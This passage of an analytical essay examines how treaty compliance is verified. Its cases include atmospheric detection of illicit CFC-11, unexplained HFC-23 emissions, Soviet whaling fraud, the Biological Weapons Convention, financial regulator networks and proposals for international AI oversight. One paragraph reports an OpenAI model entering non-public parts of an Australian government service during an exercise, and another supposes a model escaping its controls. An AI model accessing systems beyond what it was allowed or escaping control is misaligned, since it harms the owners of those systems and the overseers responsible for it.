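Checking every state every year would be expensive, so under many treaties each state fills in a form about its own conduct and a small secretariat compiles the answers. Assessors in a peer review can make mistakes or be lenient with friendly states, but they at least ask questions. A secretariat that only compiles self-reports usually has neither the staff nor the authority to verify them, so it depends on others to notice a false report.

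The best-documented case concerns CFC-11, an ozone-destroying gas that manufacturers used for decades to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987 and its later amendments, governments agreed to end production worldwide by 2010. They report their production and trade each year to the Ozone Secretariat, a small UN office in Nairobi. According to those reports, the world had made almost no CFC-11 since 2006.

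### How air samples revealed new production

The US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration (NOAA) has measured CFC-11 in the air for decades. Staff at 12 remote sites fill pairs of flasks with clean air about once a week and send them to a laboratory in Colorado. *An unexpected and persistent increase in global emissions of ozone-depleting CFC-11* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2018) reported that the concentration fell by about 2.1 parts per trillion a year from 2002 to 2012, but by only 1.0 part per trillion a year between mid-2015 and mid-2017. The decline should have sped up, because old foam and cooling equipment had less and less CFC-11 left to leak.

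Even a falling concentration can reveal emissions, because chemists know roughly how fast the stratosphere destroys the gas. Stephen Montzka told the Associated Press (2018) that nature removes about 2% of the CFC-11 in the air each year. If the total shrinks more slowly than that, new gas must be replacing some of the loss:

$$E = B\left(\frac{1}{\tau} - d\right)$$

Here $E$ is the amount emitted in a year, $B$ is the amount in the atmosphere, $\tau$ is the average number of years the gas lasts there, and $d$ is the fraction by which $B$ fell that year. With a lifetime of 57.5 years, $1/\tau$ is 1.74%. Between 2002 and 2012 the atmosphere held roughly 5.7 million tonnes of CFC-11, and this fell by 0.85% a year, so emissions were about 51,000 tonnes a year. By 2015–2017 it held about 5.3 million tonnes and the fall had slowed to 0.4% a year, which implies emissions of about 71,000 tonnes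 a year. The NOAA team's model, which treats the two hemispheres and the stratosphere separately, gives 54,000 tonnes a year for the first period and 67,000 for 2014–2016, an increase of 13,000 tonnes, give or take 5,000.

This calculation assumes that the air circulates the same way every year. If the winds that lift CFC-11 into the stratosphere weaken, the concentration falls more slowly even though nobody has emitted more. When Montzka and colleagues simulated the actual weather, they found the weather might account for up to half of the apparent increase in emissions.

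That could explain only part of the change. Air takes about a year to mix across the equator, so new emissions in the north raise the concentration there first. The difference between the hemispheres grew by half after 2012, and none of the simulations with constant emissions reproduced this. At the Mauna Loa observatory in Hawaii, which receives air from eastern Asia in autumn, CFC-11 also began to rise and fall together with other industrial gases from that region. Leaks from old products could explain the extra emissions only if the share escaping each year had doubled. The NOAA team concluded that somebody was probably making CFC-11 again.

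### From a hemisphere to two provinces

Hawaii is too far from Asia for measurements there to show which country was responsible. Matthew Rigby, an atmospheric chemist at the University of Bristol, told the science magazine Eos that a signal becomes more diffuse the further it travels. He and his colleagues therefore used two stations much closer to the source, Gosan on the South Korean island of Jeju and Hateruma on a small Japanese island near Taiwan.

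Instruments there take frequent measurements, which show a steady background with sharp peaks whenever polluted air passes. For each measurement, a computer model uses weather records to calculate where the air had recently been close to the ground. A single peak can be traced only to a long, blurred strip of land, but because the wind changes, the strips cross many times over several years. The researchers look for the map of emissions that best reproduces all the measurements, including those from days when air from a suspected region arrived clean.

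In May 2019 Rigby and colleagues reported in *Nature* that eastern China had emitted about 7,000 tonnes more CFC-11 a year in 2014–2017 than in 2008–2012, with the increase mainly in and around Shandong and Hebei provinces. That was at least 40% to 60% of the global increase. According to the Ozone Secretariat, nobody could locate the rest because too few monitoring stations were near enough to other possible sources.

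| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2013 | Emissions begin to rise |
| 2016 | NOAA scientists discuss the slowdown at conferences, still unsure whether emissions or winds are the cause |
| November 2017 | They submit their paper |
| May 2018 | *Nature* publishes it |
| June–July 2018 | Journalists and campaigners point to factories in China |
| July 2018 | Chinese authorities demolish two illegal plants |
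| May 2019 | Rigby and colleagues trace about half of the increase to eastern China |
| End of 2019 | Global emissions are back to about the level of 2008–2012 |
| February 2021 | Scientists report the fall |

Five years passed between the first extra emissions and the published warning, largely because the signal was small. The slowdown was about one part per trillion a year, and scientists needed several years of data to distinguish it from the effects of weather. Some of NOAA's results had also differed by 0.2 parts per trillion a year from those of the other main network, the Advanced Global Atmospheric Gases Experiment (AGAGE), until NOAA revised its calibration in 2016.

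After the NOAA paper appeared, the Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, and the *New York Times* contacted people in the foam trade, and within weeks their investigations pointed to eight Chinese factories. UN Environment responded that the scale of the emissions suggested a wider problem. The campaigners did not need a chemical laboratory to make these inquiries, but they had no particular reason to make them before the paper was published.

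### How China responded

The two plants demolished in July 2018 were small and well hidden. According to the Government of China's *Report of China on progress made in the monitoring and management system* (2019), one was behind a seafood-processing workshop in Liaoning and the other was in an idle factory in Henan. Officials inspected 1,172 companies that autumn and fined six of them a total of 1.4 million yuan (about $200,000) for using CFC-11. They found a third illegal plant in May 2019.

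The authorities seized 43 tonnes of CFC-11 at the three sites. The extra emissions from eastern China were 7,000 tonnes a year, so the seizure equaled a little over two days of them. Either the inspectors missed most of the producers, or the producers had already stopped or moved their stock.

Chinese officials disputed the scale. *Efforts to clamp out ozone-depleting substances* (Hou, 2019), an article in the state-owned *China Daily*, quotes a statement welcoming foreign monitoring but citing "great uncertainty" in the study's estimates of how much gas came from where. An industry association had calculated that sales of legal foaming agents matched China's foam output, which suggested that little CFC-11 was being used. But the same article reports 14 illegal cases involving CFC-11 between 2010 and mid-2018, so officials knew that some production had continued. Nothing published shows that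 the central government knew how much. A state can therefore file a false report without meaning to deceive, and international inspectors who visited only the declared chemical plants would have missed these workshops too.

China's more promising measures targeted carbon tetrachloride, the raw material for CFC-11. Only 16 companies in the country generated it, as a by-product of making other chemicals. From June 2019 the environment ministry stationed officials at all 16 to track where it went, and ordered the companies to install automatic meters. Manufacturers of a related gas also offered rewards of up to 500,000 yuan for information about illegal production.

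*A decline in global CFC-11 emissions during 2018−2019* (Montzka, Dutton and colleagues, 2021) found that emissions fell by 18,000 ± 6,000 tonnes in one year. The fall came too early for the pandemic to have caused it. According to NOAA (2021), eastern China accounted for about 60% (± 30 percentage points) of the decline.

By exposing the business, the 2018 paper probably helped to end it and certainly made enforcement more urgent, but some producers may have cut back before anyone published anything. NOAA notes that emissions of related chemicals suggest production in eastern China was already shrinking during 2017 and 2018. The measurements can't show how much of the fall would have happened anyway.

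The 2022 assessment by the protocol's scientific advisers, which NOAA summarises, found that gaps in the monitoring network were too large to tell whether all illegal production had ended. The network may also have missed earlier cheating. The Ozone Secretariat gives an estimate of 10,000 to 40,000 tonnes of unexplained production a year for 2007–2012, when emissions looked steady and attracted little attention outside the field. Much of the CFC-11 that the illegal plants made is still in foam in the walls of buildings and will leak for decades. Montzka and colleagues estimate that unreported production added between 90,000 and 725,000 tonnes to the world's stock in foam.

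### HFC-23, a discrepancy that nobody has explained

The same methods have had much less effect on HFC-23, a greenhouse gas more than 12,000 times as powerful as carbon dioxide over a century. Chemical plants produce it as a by-product of making HCFC-22, a refrigerant and raw material for plastics, and they can burn it instead of releasing it. China and India, which made about three quarters of the world's HCFC-22 in 2017, began large programmes to do this in 2015. Kieran Stanley and colleagues calculated in 2020 that if the reported destruction had taken place, global emissions would have dropped by 87% between 2014 and 2017. Air measurements showed that emissions had instead risen, reaching a record 15,900 tonnes in 2018.

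Measured emissions had fallen to 14,200 tonnes by 2023, 16% below a revised estimate of the peak, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Issues for discussion* (2025). The protocol's technology panel added up every industrial source it knew of and reached only 1,600 to 3,700 tonnes. Its scientific panel estimates the gap between measured and reported emissions at 11,400 tonnes, with a margin of error of 12,800, presumably because the figures for destruction are unreliable. Neither panel can explain the difference. Regional measurements account for only about 43% of the global total.

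Plants may be destroying less HFC-23 than they report, or somebody may be making HCFC-22 without reporting it. The equipment for destroying HFC-23 seems to work. Dominique Rust and colleagues released a tracer gas at a Dutch factory, compared it with the HFC-23 measured downwind, and reported in 2024 that the factory was destroying most of its by-product. The same test at other plants would help show which explanation is right, but the operators and their governments would have to agree.

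The parties have so far mostly asked for more information. In 2024 they approved revised reporting forms in *Decision XXXVI/12*, and TEAP (2026), the technology panel's latest progress report, lists another study of HFC-23 for September 2026. China went further in February 2026, when its environment ministry issued a circular tightening control of these gases, including by-products, according to IGSD's *China Strengthens Lifecycle Management of Ozone‑Depleting Substances and HFCs* (2026). It will take at least a year or two of air measurements to see whether the circular works.

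### Soviet whaling

The International Whaling Commission, which governments set up under a 1946 convention, limited catches and banned the hunting of some species, but it relied on each country to report its own catch. Yulia Ivashchenko and Phillip Clapham later reconstructed the Soviet Union's true catches and found that it had killed about 534,000 whales after the Second World War and left almost 180,000 of them out of its reports. In the southern hemisphere, it reported killing 2,710 humpbacks but had killed more than 48,000.

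Outsiders saw part of the result when humpback numbers off Australia and New Zealand collapsed around 1960 and the whaling stations there closed. But they could not tell from the shortage who had killed the whales, and the factory ships processed the carcasses at sea, far from any witness. Scientists estimating how many whales were left had to use the false catch figures, so their estimates were wrong too.

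The cheating became much harder in 1972, when whaling countries began putting observers on each other's ships. These observers were officials from rival whaling nations, so inspectors borrowed from other countries can make a large difference if they are on board. The earlier catches stayed secret for another two decades. Soviet biologists and whaling inspectors had kept some of the real records, and Alexey Yablokov, a biologist then advising President Yeltsin, made the fraud public in 1993 and 1994. By then, about 45 years had passed since the first false reports, and the government that sent them no longer existed.

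### A convention with almost nothing to measure

The Biological Weapons Convention, in force since 1975, forbids states to develop, produce or stockpile germs and toxins as weapons. It has nearly 190 members and no inspectors. Its Implementation Support Unit in Geneva has about four staff, who help states with their paperwork and collect their annual declarations about laboratories, vaccine plants and unusual outbreaks. A little over half of the members send declarations, and the unit has no mandate to check them.

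A larger staff could not do much from Geneva. Vaccine makers use the same fermenters as a weapons programme would. Anthrax and plague occur in nature, so a trace of either proves little, and a laboratory can destroy its stock and grow more within days. Such work normally releases nothing that an instrument in another country could detect.

The Soviet Union helped launch the convention and then secretly expanded its weapons programme until it employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The government blamed contaminated meat, and some Western scientists found this plausible. Western governments learned the true size of the programme largely from Vladimir Pasechnik, a senior scientist who defected to Britain in 1989.

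Yeltsin acknowledged the military's responsibility in 1992. Matthew Meselson and colleagues then visited the city, worked out where the victims had been on the day of the leak, and showed that most had been in a narrow strip downwind of the laboratory. They reasoned much as the scientists who traced CFC-11 did, but the evidence was in families' memories and in a city closed to foreigners, so nobody could use it for 13 years.

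Without independent evidence, members have no good way to settle an accusation. In 2022 Russia alleged that American-backed laboratories in Ukraine were working on biological weapons and asked the UN Security Council to investigate under the Biological Weapons Convention. Only Russia and China voted for the request. The Council may well have been right to reject it, but the vote reflected how far other governments believed Russia and produced no evidence about the laboratories.

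### What outsiders need

Scientists need a signal that crosses the border and has few innocent explanations to catch a false report from outside the country. CFC-11 is unusually suitable because it has no natural source and lasts for decades. If the illegal factories had made a gas that broke down within days, the flasks at the South Pole would have contained none of it.

Somebody other than the suspected state also has to pay for the instruments. China could not switch off the station on Jeju. It planned to build its own stations from 2021, which should help its officials find illegal plants, but the stations' results would count as verification only if foreign scientists could check the measurements. Foreign networks' measurements must be open to checking too. AGAGE publishes its data, so a government that doubts the analysis can repeat it. NOAA's *Discovery in 2018 posed first real test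 of the Montreal Protocol* cited two independent networks when it reported that emissions had fallen, which made the finding harder to dismiss than a single laboratory's result.

Finally, there has to be a forum where the accused government must answer. The parties to the Montreal Protocol meet every year, and their Implementation Committee has handled individual cases of non-compliance since the early 1990s (see Victor 1996 on its first years). *China faces pressure over illegal greenhouse gas production* (Climate Home News) reports that the parties at the 2018 meeting told the secretariat to consider how to respond to illegal production, working with the fund that pays developing countries to give up these chemicals. China received money from that fund, so it had a financial reason to cooperate as well as a reputation to protect.

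The forum was weaker than this account suggests. The parties do not seem to have formally found China in non-compliance, and the procedure was designed mainly for states that report their own failures. The Environmental Investigation Agency's *2025 EIA Briefing to the Informal Meeting on Facilitating Implementation* (2025) cites a paper by the secretariat on potential gaps in the procedure. The same forum has had HFC-23 before it for years without resolving the issue, even though the signal, the instruments and the data all exist. The obvious difference from the China case is that nobody has yet shown which plants or countries are responsible for most of the HFC-23 emissions.

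### Who pays for the instruments?

The Ozone Secretariat neither ran nor paid for the measurements that exposed the CFC-11 emissions. The US government funds NOAA's network and, through NASA, part of AGAGE. Britain, Australia, South Korea and Japan pay for much of the rest, including the stations near China. These governments built the networks for research, and detecting treaty violations was a by-product. Scientists were also partly lucky that two good stations stood downwind of Shandong. If the same factories had been in central Asia or South America, scientists would probably have seen the global rise in emissions but been unable to trace it.

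A science budget can disappear for reasons unrelated to the treaty. The US administration proposed closing the NOAA laboratory that runs the flask network in its 2026 budget request, although Congress continued to fund the agency's research. The World Meteorological Organization warned in September 2026 that the world was losing its ability to track the ozone layer's long-term recovery, according to Arete News' *Ozone recovery advances as the global monitoring network shrinks* (2026).

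More stations would be cheap compared with an inspectorate. The Ozone Secretariat estimates that one station with its own laboratory instrument would cost $1.1 million to $2.4 million over five years, including two years of trial sampling with flasks. Ten new stations, four with instruments on site and six using flasks, would cost $10 million to $25 million over the same five years. Even the higher figure is about $5 million a year, less than 3% of what the IAEA spends on safeguards. The stations would provide evidence about only one group of gases, but they would cover undeclared factories as well as declared ones.

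The parties have started on a smaller scale. Until June 2025, an EU-funded pilot project collected air on Bhola Island in Bangladesh and sent it to Bristol for analysis. The European Union has offered another €4.5 million, which should pay for trial sampling at three sites in poorly covered regions. The parties also allocated $400,000 from the protocol's trust fund for 2025, and the secretariat had used $60,000 of it by September.

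New stations need a tower at least 30 metres high, reliable electricity, and a local partner who can get flasks through customs. The organisation that monitors the ban on nuclear tests already has many such sites in its planned network of 321 stations, and the secretariat has asked about putting air samplers there. But the stations belong to the states that host them, so each government would have to agree to accept equipment that might expose emissions from its own factories.

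## Can regulators cooperate when their states are rivals?

Evidence that a state has broken a rule is of little use if other governments won't act on it, and some may be the offender's allies or customers. But regulators often get on better than their governments do. American and Chinese officials sit together on the Basel Committee, and a Chinese expert helped to grade American banking rules in 2014. Legal scholars have argued for almost thirty years about how far regulators from rival states can cooperate.

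### The argument over regulator networks

Anne-Marie Slaughter, an American international lawyer, made the best-known case for optimism in a *Foreign Affairs* essay (Slaughter, 1997). She argued that the state was separating into its parts, such as courts and regulatory agencies, and that each part was building its own links with its counterparts abroad. A bank supervisor in Washington does much the same job as one in Tokyo, and the two can deal with each other without going through their foreign ministries.

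*A New World Order* (Slaughter 2004) describes three effects of these links. National rules become more alike because regulators learn from each other, and compliance improves because experienced agencies train weaker ones. Cooperation on individual cases gets easier because an official who needs evidence from abroad knows whom to call. Much of this depends on trust. Regulators who meet several times a year learn whom they can rely on, and each has a reputation among colleagues to protect.

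Kal Raustiala, another American law professor, emphasized power more in a 2002 article. He studied securities, competition and environmental regulators and found that rules spread mainly from the United States and the European Union to other countries. The large agencies offered model laws and training. Smaller countries had good reason to accept, because a rule becomes more useful as more countries adopt it. For instance, a regulator whose law resembles the American one can more easily get American help with a fraud case. Raustiala expected networks to support treaties more often than replace them.

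In *Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009), a post on the international law blog Opinio Juris, Pierre-Hugues Verdier argued that networks of national regulators work only while governments want roughly the same thing. Regulators answer to legislatures and industries at home, so they can't simply pursue what is best for the world. Unlike a president, they also can't trade a concession on one subject for a concession on another. When a rule would hurt some countries more than others, they therefore tend to weaken it or accept whatever the strongest state wants. Once they agree on a rule, a regulator under pressure at home may still apply it loosely.

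Verdier's main example was the 1988 Basel accord. It raised banks' capital in the early 1990s, but banks gradually persuaded their national regulators to treat them more leniently, and the Basel Committee could do almost nothing about it. He thought networks had done better at coordinating fraud investigations among rich countries and reducing delays in reviews of international mergers.

Opinio Juris' *Response to Transnational Regulatory Networks and Their Limits* (2009) defends networks by listing their achievements, including accounting standards and, again, bank capital. Verdier's complaint about monitoring is now partly out of date, because the Basel Committee began monitoring through the RCAP in 2012. But the EU has kept the derivatives exemption that the RCAP report criticised in 2014, so monitoring did not solve the enforcement problem. Slaughter herself later recalled in strategy+business,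 a management magazine, that in the 1990s she had seen networks as "a kind of panacea".

### Two problems with different solutions

Two simple games make the disagreement more precise. Suppose states A and B must each choose a technical rule, such as the format banks use to identify who sent a payment. The first number in each cell is A's gain, and the second is B's.

| | B uses rule X | B uses rule Y |
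|---|---|---|
| **A uses rule X** | 3, 3 | 1, 1 |
| **A uses rule Y** | 1, 1 | 3, 3 |

If both states use rule X, either would reduce its own payoff from 3 to 1 by switching alone, so nobody has to police the agreement. The states only need to meet and agree on a rule, which a small secretariat can arrange.

Agreement is harder if rule X gives state A a payoff of 4 and state B only 2, while rule Y does the reverse. Both states still prefer either rule to having no common rule, but each will hold out for the one that gives it more. A body that decides by consensus can then get stuck, as the IPCC did over its timetable.

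In the second game, each state can hold back from something dangerous or race ahead with it.

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

Whatever B does, A gains by racing, and the same is true for B. They both end up with 1 when they could have had 3. A promise to hold back doesn't help unless breaking it costs something. Suppose B discovers secret racing with probability $p$, and discovery costs the cheater $L$. Cheating on a restrained rival then brings an expected $4 - pL$, so holding back is stable if

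$$3 \ge 4 - pL, \quad \text{or} \quad pL \ge 1$$

If the chance of detection is one in two, the penalty must be at least 2. If the chance is one in ten, the penalty must be at least 10, which is far more than the cheater could win. The 1 in this condition is the temptation, or how much more cheating pays than keeping the promise. If successful cheating paid 10 instead of 4, the temptation would be 7, and $pL$ would have to be at least that large.

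Fear can also restart the race. If A believes that B is already racing, A expects a payoff of 0 from holding back and 1 from joining in. Detection can therefore also reassure A, if A would probably have noticed B cheating. Trust between officials helps too, because they can clear up a misunderstanding before their governments react. But regulators can't vouch for a programme that their own army hides from them.

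A network body can raise $p$ a great deal when the evidence is a published law, less when it is in a supervisor's files, and very little when it is in a secret laboratory. It can raise $L$ by publishing an unfavorable finding about a state or by listing it, but others must impose most of the penalty, and doing so may harm their own interests.

### China as a member, and Russia as a suspended one

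China joined the FATF in 2007, and the Basel Committee and the FSB in 2009. In 2013 a Basel Committee assessment team graded its capital rules compliant, after Chinese regulators had corrected some of them during the review. The FATF's 2019 report, by an IMF-led team, was harsher, giving China the lowest grade on four of the 11 outcomes. China has since tightened its rules on companies' beneficial owners and rewritten its anti-money-laundering law, effective January 2025, ahead of its next evaluation.

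All this happened while the United States and China were imposing tariffs on each other and Washington was restricting exports of advanced chips. Slaughter's theory predicts that regulators will keep cooperating through such disputes, but banking is an easy test of it, because China's largest banks have branches in New York and London and need foreign supervisors to trust them. Weak rules at home would put that access at risk and gain China little, so its position is much closer to the first game than the second.

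Russia's invasion of Ukraine in February 2022 tested the bodies more severely. When the BIS suspended the Russian central bank two weeks later, a spokesperson said it was following international sanctions and would not let anyone use it to evade them, according to Euronews' *BIS suspends Russia central bank from all services* (2022). The FSB's *Members of Standing Committee on Budget and Resources* still lists Russia's deputy finance minister, Alexey Moiseev, although Russian authorities have agreed to stay away for now. Yet Russian central bankers regularly attend meetings of the G20, which created the FSB, according to the Bank of Russia's *International cooperation*.

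The Basel Committee and the FSB carried on without the Russians and lost some information, such as Russia's progress on Basel III. The loss was tolerable because sanctions had already cut most large Russian banks off from Western markets. Leaving out a country whose banks were still active worldwide would have been much riskier.

The FATF suspended Russia's membership on 24 February 2023, barring Russian officials from its meetings and documents, the Pakistani newspaper Dawn reported. Russia must still apply the FATF's standards and pay its dues, according to FATF (2024). It also keeps its full rights in the Eurasian Group, the FATF-style regional body for much of the former Soviet Union. The group has its secretariat in Moscow and its members include China and India, so officials from all three countries can still evaluate their neighbours together.

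Ukraine wanted the FATF to put Russia on one of its lists too. The Japan Times (2023) carried a Bloomberg report that Russia had threatened defence and energy deals with India unless India helped prevent this. Before the June 2023 plenary, Russia approached more than half a dozen countries, including Saudi Arabia, Turkey and the United Arab Emirates. Nardelli (2023) reported in *Russia Lobbies Mexico, MidEast to Stave Off New FATF Restrictions* that a Russian agency also warned Mexico of "serious difficulties" for projects involving the oil company Lukoil and Russia's payment cards.

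In October 2024 Ukraine tried again to have Russia blacklisted, submitting a dossier on Russia's dealings with North Korea and Iran. The FATF needs a consensus to blacklist a country, and China, India, Saudi Arabia, South Africa and Brazil opposed it, according to Reuters sources cited in RBC-Ukraine's *FATF doesn't add Russia to blacklist, as several countries oppose*. Tom Keatinge, a specialist in financial crime at a London research institute, called the FATF "fractured" on geopolitics in The Kyiv Independent's *Anti-money laundering watchdog refuses to blacklist Russia* (2024). The FATF noted that Russia's membership was still suspended in June 2026, and Russia was still on neither the blacklist nor the grey list after the October plenary.

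In terms of the second game, $p$ was close to 1 because the invasion was public. The difficulty was $L$. Members agreed to suspend Russia, probably because the suspension required nothing more of them. Blacklisting Russia would have obliged them to make their own banks check Russian business more closely, and India, China and Brazil did a lot of business with Russia.

Members could also give a more principled reason for not listing Russia. The lists are for countries with weak controls, and Russia's 2019 evaluation had been fairly favourable. Listing it to punish the war might have convinced other governments that the FATF's grades were political too.

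The European Union judged Russia's controls for itself. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation amending Delegated Regulation (EU) 2016/1675* (2025) added Russia to the EU's own list of high-risk countries. The Commission found that Russia's financial intelligence unit took orders from the president, that reforms had made company ownership harder to trace, and that Russia's rules on crypto-assets fell short of the FATF's. FATF assessors look for failings of this kind, but the Commission was not a neutral assessor. The EU had ordered a review of countries that the FATF had suspended but not listed, and Russia was the only such country.

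The listing took effect on 29 January 2026, according to RBC-Ukraine's *EU officially restricts financial transactions with Russia* (2026), and banks throughout the EU must now apply enhanced due diligence to Russian business. Kellerman, in *Blacklisting Russia tests EU's financial leverage*, expects this to add only marginally to the pressure on Russia and warns that restrictions on a whole country also hurt people they don't target. The episode fits Verdier's argument well, because the FATF's members could maintain a common standard without Russia's participation but could not agree on a penalty that would have cost some of them money.

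### Who talks to whom about AI?

Several governments have set up institutes that test advanced AI models for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. The institutes formed an international network in November 2024. Its ten founding members were Australia, Britain, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea and the United States. Most of the others are American allies. China was not a founding member, although Chinese research bodies have formed their own association to represent the country in such discussions. The network can help its members agree on how to run a test, but it is little evidence of whether rivals would accept each other's results.

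The United States and China have mostly dealt with each other directly. Their officials held one round of talks on AI in Geneva in May 2024, and that November their presidents agreed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Contacts picked up again in September 2026, when Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, said that Washington was willing to discuss "shared risks" (Curi and Caputo, 2026, *U.S. open to discuss AI "shared risks" with China, Bessent says*). A few days later he proposed that the two countries warn each other of AI incidents. The talks left out American controls on chip exports, according to *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China* (Stanciuc, 2026).

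The first AI dialogue between China and the United States took place within their regular trade talks, according to the Chinese commerce ministry, quoted in Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington that week, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue in November and set up a channel for incidents, as Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026) reported.

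Much was still undecided two months later. In a speech on 10 November, Bessent said the dialogue would cover how to assess advanced models before release and how to keep humans in charge, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Plan AI Incident Channel for Advanced Models* (2026). China's public summary did not mention those subjects. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), neither government had explained who would staff the channel, which incidents they would have to report, or what should happen after an alert. By 17 November they had not announced a date for the next round.

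Meanwhile, the US government was accusing Chinese companies of copying American models. Before President Trump's visit to Beijing in May, a White House memo alleged "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal advanced AI (Axios, *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit*, 2026). On 8 September three US security agencies accused six Chinese firms, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of large-scale distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one (The Next Web, *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*, September). Distillation is common and not illegal in itself, though OpenAI and Anthropic forbid customers to use it to build competing models. Chinese officials have defended it as a standard technique (Reuters, *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*, November).

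Bessent proposed incident alerts only twelve days after this accusation, so the dispute did not prevent talks about accidents. It could still make deeper cooperation harder. American companies will be reluctant to let Chinese officials test their models if they believe that access helps Chinese rivals catch up. Peer reviewers would also have no standard for judging either country's conduct on distillation, because the two governments have never agreed on a rule about it.

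### Is an AI accident like a bank failure?

Like the failure of Bankhaus Herstatt, an AI accident can cause trouble abroad. OpenAI disclosed that one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics during an internal exercise in June 2026. According to EconoTimes, the company found no evidence that the model reached records about individual patients.

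Australia is an American ally, but if the computers had belonged to the Chinese government, Beijing might have taken the intrusion for an attack. Christopher LaRoche wrote in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that the United States and China have no shared criteria for when an incident calls for a warning. Both would gain from having some, and neither would gain by using a different definition from the other. This is close to the first game, and officials who know each other could do a lot of good here. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution, a Washington think tank, suggests starting with technical information that reveals nothing sensitive.

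Testing models before release is more like setting capital requirements. Tests take time, so a country that lets its companies skip them may give them a head start, just as lenient capital rules give banks an advantage. The temptation to do this is limited, because companies need other governments' permission to sell their models abroad. A common minimum standard with peer review might work about as well as Basel III, which countries have adopted slowly and with exceptions for powerful industries.

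Cheating is harder to deter when it involves military uses or a lead that a government believes would be decisive. A state could develop its strongest models without telling even its own AI institute, so $p$ might be low. Suppose $p$ is one in ten and successful cheating is worth 10. The penalty would then have to be 70, since $pL$ must reach 7. It is hard to see who would impose it, because the countries that would not burden their own trade with Russia would have to burden their trade with China or the United States.

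The rival could punish the cheater by racing too. In one further round, the cheater would get 1 instead of 3, a loss of 2. With the original payoffs, that is enough to deter cheating if the chance of detection is at least one half. The threat would not deter cheating if the first side to cheat gained a lead that the other could never make up, because no later round would then matter.

These numbers are invented, and both governments may overestimate what a lead in AI is worth. But they will act on what they believe, and a network body has no obvious way to change their minds. It also can't entirely separate accident reporting from military advantage. A government that warns its rival that a model has escaped its controls also reveals what the model can do, so each government has a reason to stay silent about its most capable systems. Until the two sides agree on what counts as a reportable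 incident, they can stay silent without breaking a promise.

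## What would an AI body of this kind need, and what would it cost?

In September 2026, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission called for mandatory testing of frontier AI (the most capable models) and for a possible international body to oversee it (Stanciuc, *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*, 2026). The same week, President Trump told the UN General Assembly that his government would not accept any "globalist scheme" to control the technology (Global Times, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). In November, António Guterres asked governments to agree within a year on a framework with independent oversight (Xinhua, *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide*, 2026).

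A network body would be relatively easy to set up, because non-binding standards need no treaty and therefore no vote in the US Senate.

### The proposals

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) gives the most detailed plan, though it covers only civilian AI. States would set up an International AI Organization (IAIO) to carry out jurisdictional certification, which means deciding whether a state's regulatory system, rather than a particular company, meets an agreed standard. The plan borrows from the FATF and from the UN agencies for aviation and shipping. In aviation, the US regulator checks whether other countries meet the international standards, and can stop a country's airlines from flying to the United States if the country does not meet them.

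Under the IAIO plan, the international body certifies states, and only a developer's own government inspects the company. This helps protect companies' secrets. International staff who inspected the leading developers would learn how to build the most advanced models, and some might take that knowledge home. The drawback is that other states have to trust each government's account of its own developers.

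Shlomit Wagman, who headed Israel's anti-money-laundering authority and chaired a FATF group on risk, wants something closer to the FATF (*I helped design the system that brought down ISIS financing*, 2026). She would start with a few shared norms, turn them into criteria based on real-world results, and have panels of public and private experts judge both states and companies. Those that complied would get access to markets. She thinks an understanding between the United States and China is essential, backed by a wider group such as the G20. Her plan goes further than the FATF, which never grades individual banks. A panel that graded an AI company would need to see its models, and the private experts who understood them best would often work for its competitors.

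The Special Competitive Studies Project (SCSP), an American think tank founded by the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, proposes a forum under the G20 in *The Forum on AI Risk and Resilience (FAIRR)*. The forum would issue non-binding rules and run peer reviews. Companies with large enough models would be voting members, but states would have twice as many votes in total. These would be divided among states by how many of the companies each hosts, with a minimum of one vote per state. If 12 companies qualified, with one vote each, and six were American, the states would have 24 votes and the United States would get about 12 of them. The United States and its companies would together hold about 18 of the 36 votes. SCSP wants to keep the leading countries from setting up rival forums, but this formula would let the most important member block criticism of itself.

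Other proposals start from the FSB or the Basel Committee. In 2023, Ian Bremmer, who runs the consultancy Eurasia Group, and the AI entrepreneur Mustafa Suleyman proposed a "Geotechnology Stability Board". They also proposed a scientific panel like the IPCC and, according to GZERO Media, a third body to monitor an arms race. *The Group Chat Where World Leaders Are Racing to Create AI Controls* (Zeff, Hinshaw and Parkinson, 2026) reports that Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, who chaired the FSB from 2011 to 2018, has suggested a "technology stability" body. Pablo Hernández de Cos offered financial regulation as a blueprint for AI in January 2024, when he chaired the Basel Committee (Verdict).

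### From a standard to a certificate

Under the IAIO plan, the standard would specify which licences governments should require, and Trager and colleagues sketch three. A developer would need one licence for each model trained with more than a set amount of computation, for example $10^{24}$ floating-point operations (single steps of arithmetic). It would need a second licence to work on such models at all, and would have to show that its computers are secure and that it has followed the rules in the past. The owner of a data centre with more than about 1,000 specialised chips would need the third, and could not rent computing power to unlicensed developers.

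The two example thresholds fit together. Suppose each chip can perform $10^{15}$ operations a second, roughly the peak speed of a leading chip in 2023, and training uses 40% of that. The smallest licensed data centre would then reach the threshold in about a month:

$$\frac{10^{24}}{1{,}000 \times 10^{15} \times 0.4} = 2.5 \times 10^{6}\ \text{seconds} \approx 29\ \text{days}$$

Faster chips shorten this time, and better algorithms make a given amount of computation more powerful, so the body would have to revise both numbers often.

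Each government would next write the licences into its own law and appoint a regulator. A Canadian company planning a model above the threshold, for example, would tell the regulator in advance what data, training method and hardware it would use. The company or an outside tester would assess the model's risks, and the regulator would check that the training ran on the declared hardware. Data centres would have to report customers who train such models, giving the regulator a second record to compare with the company's.

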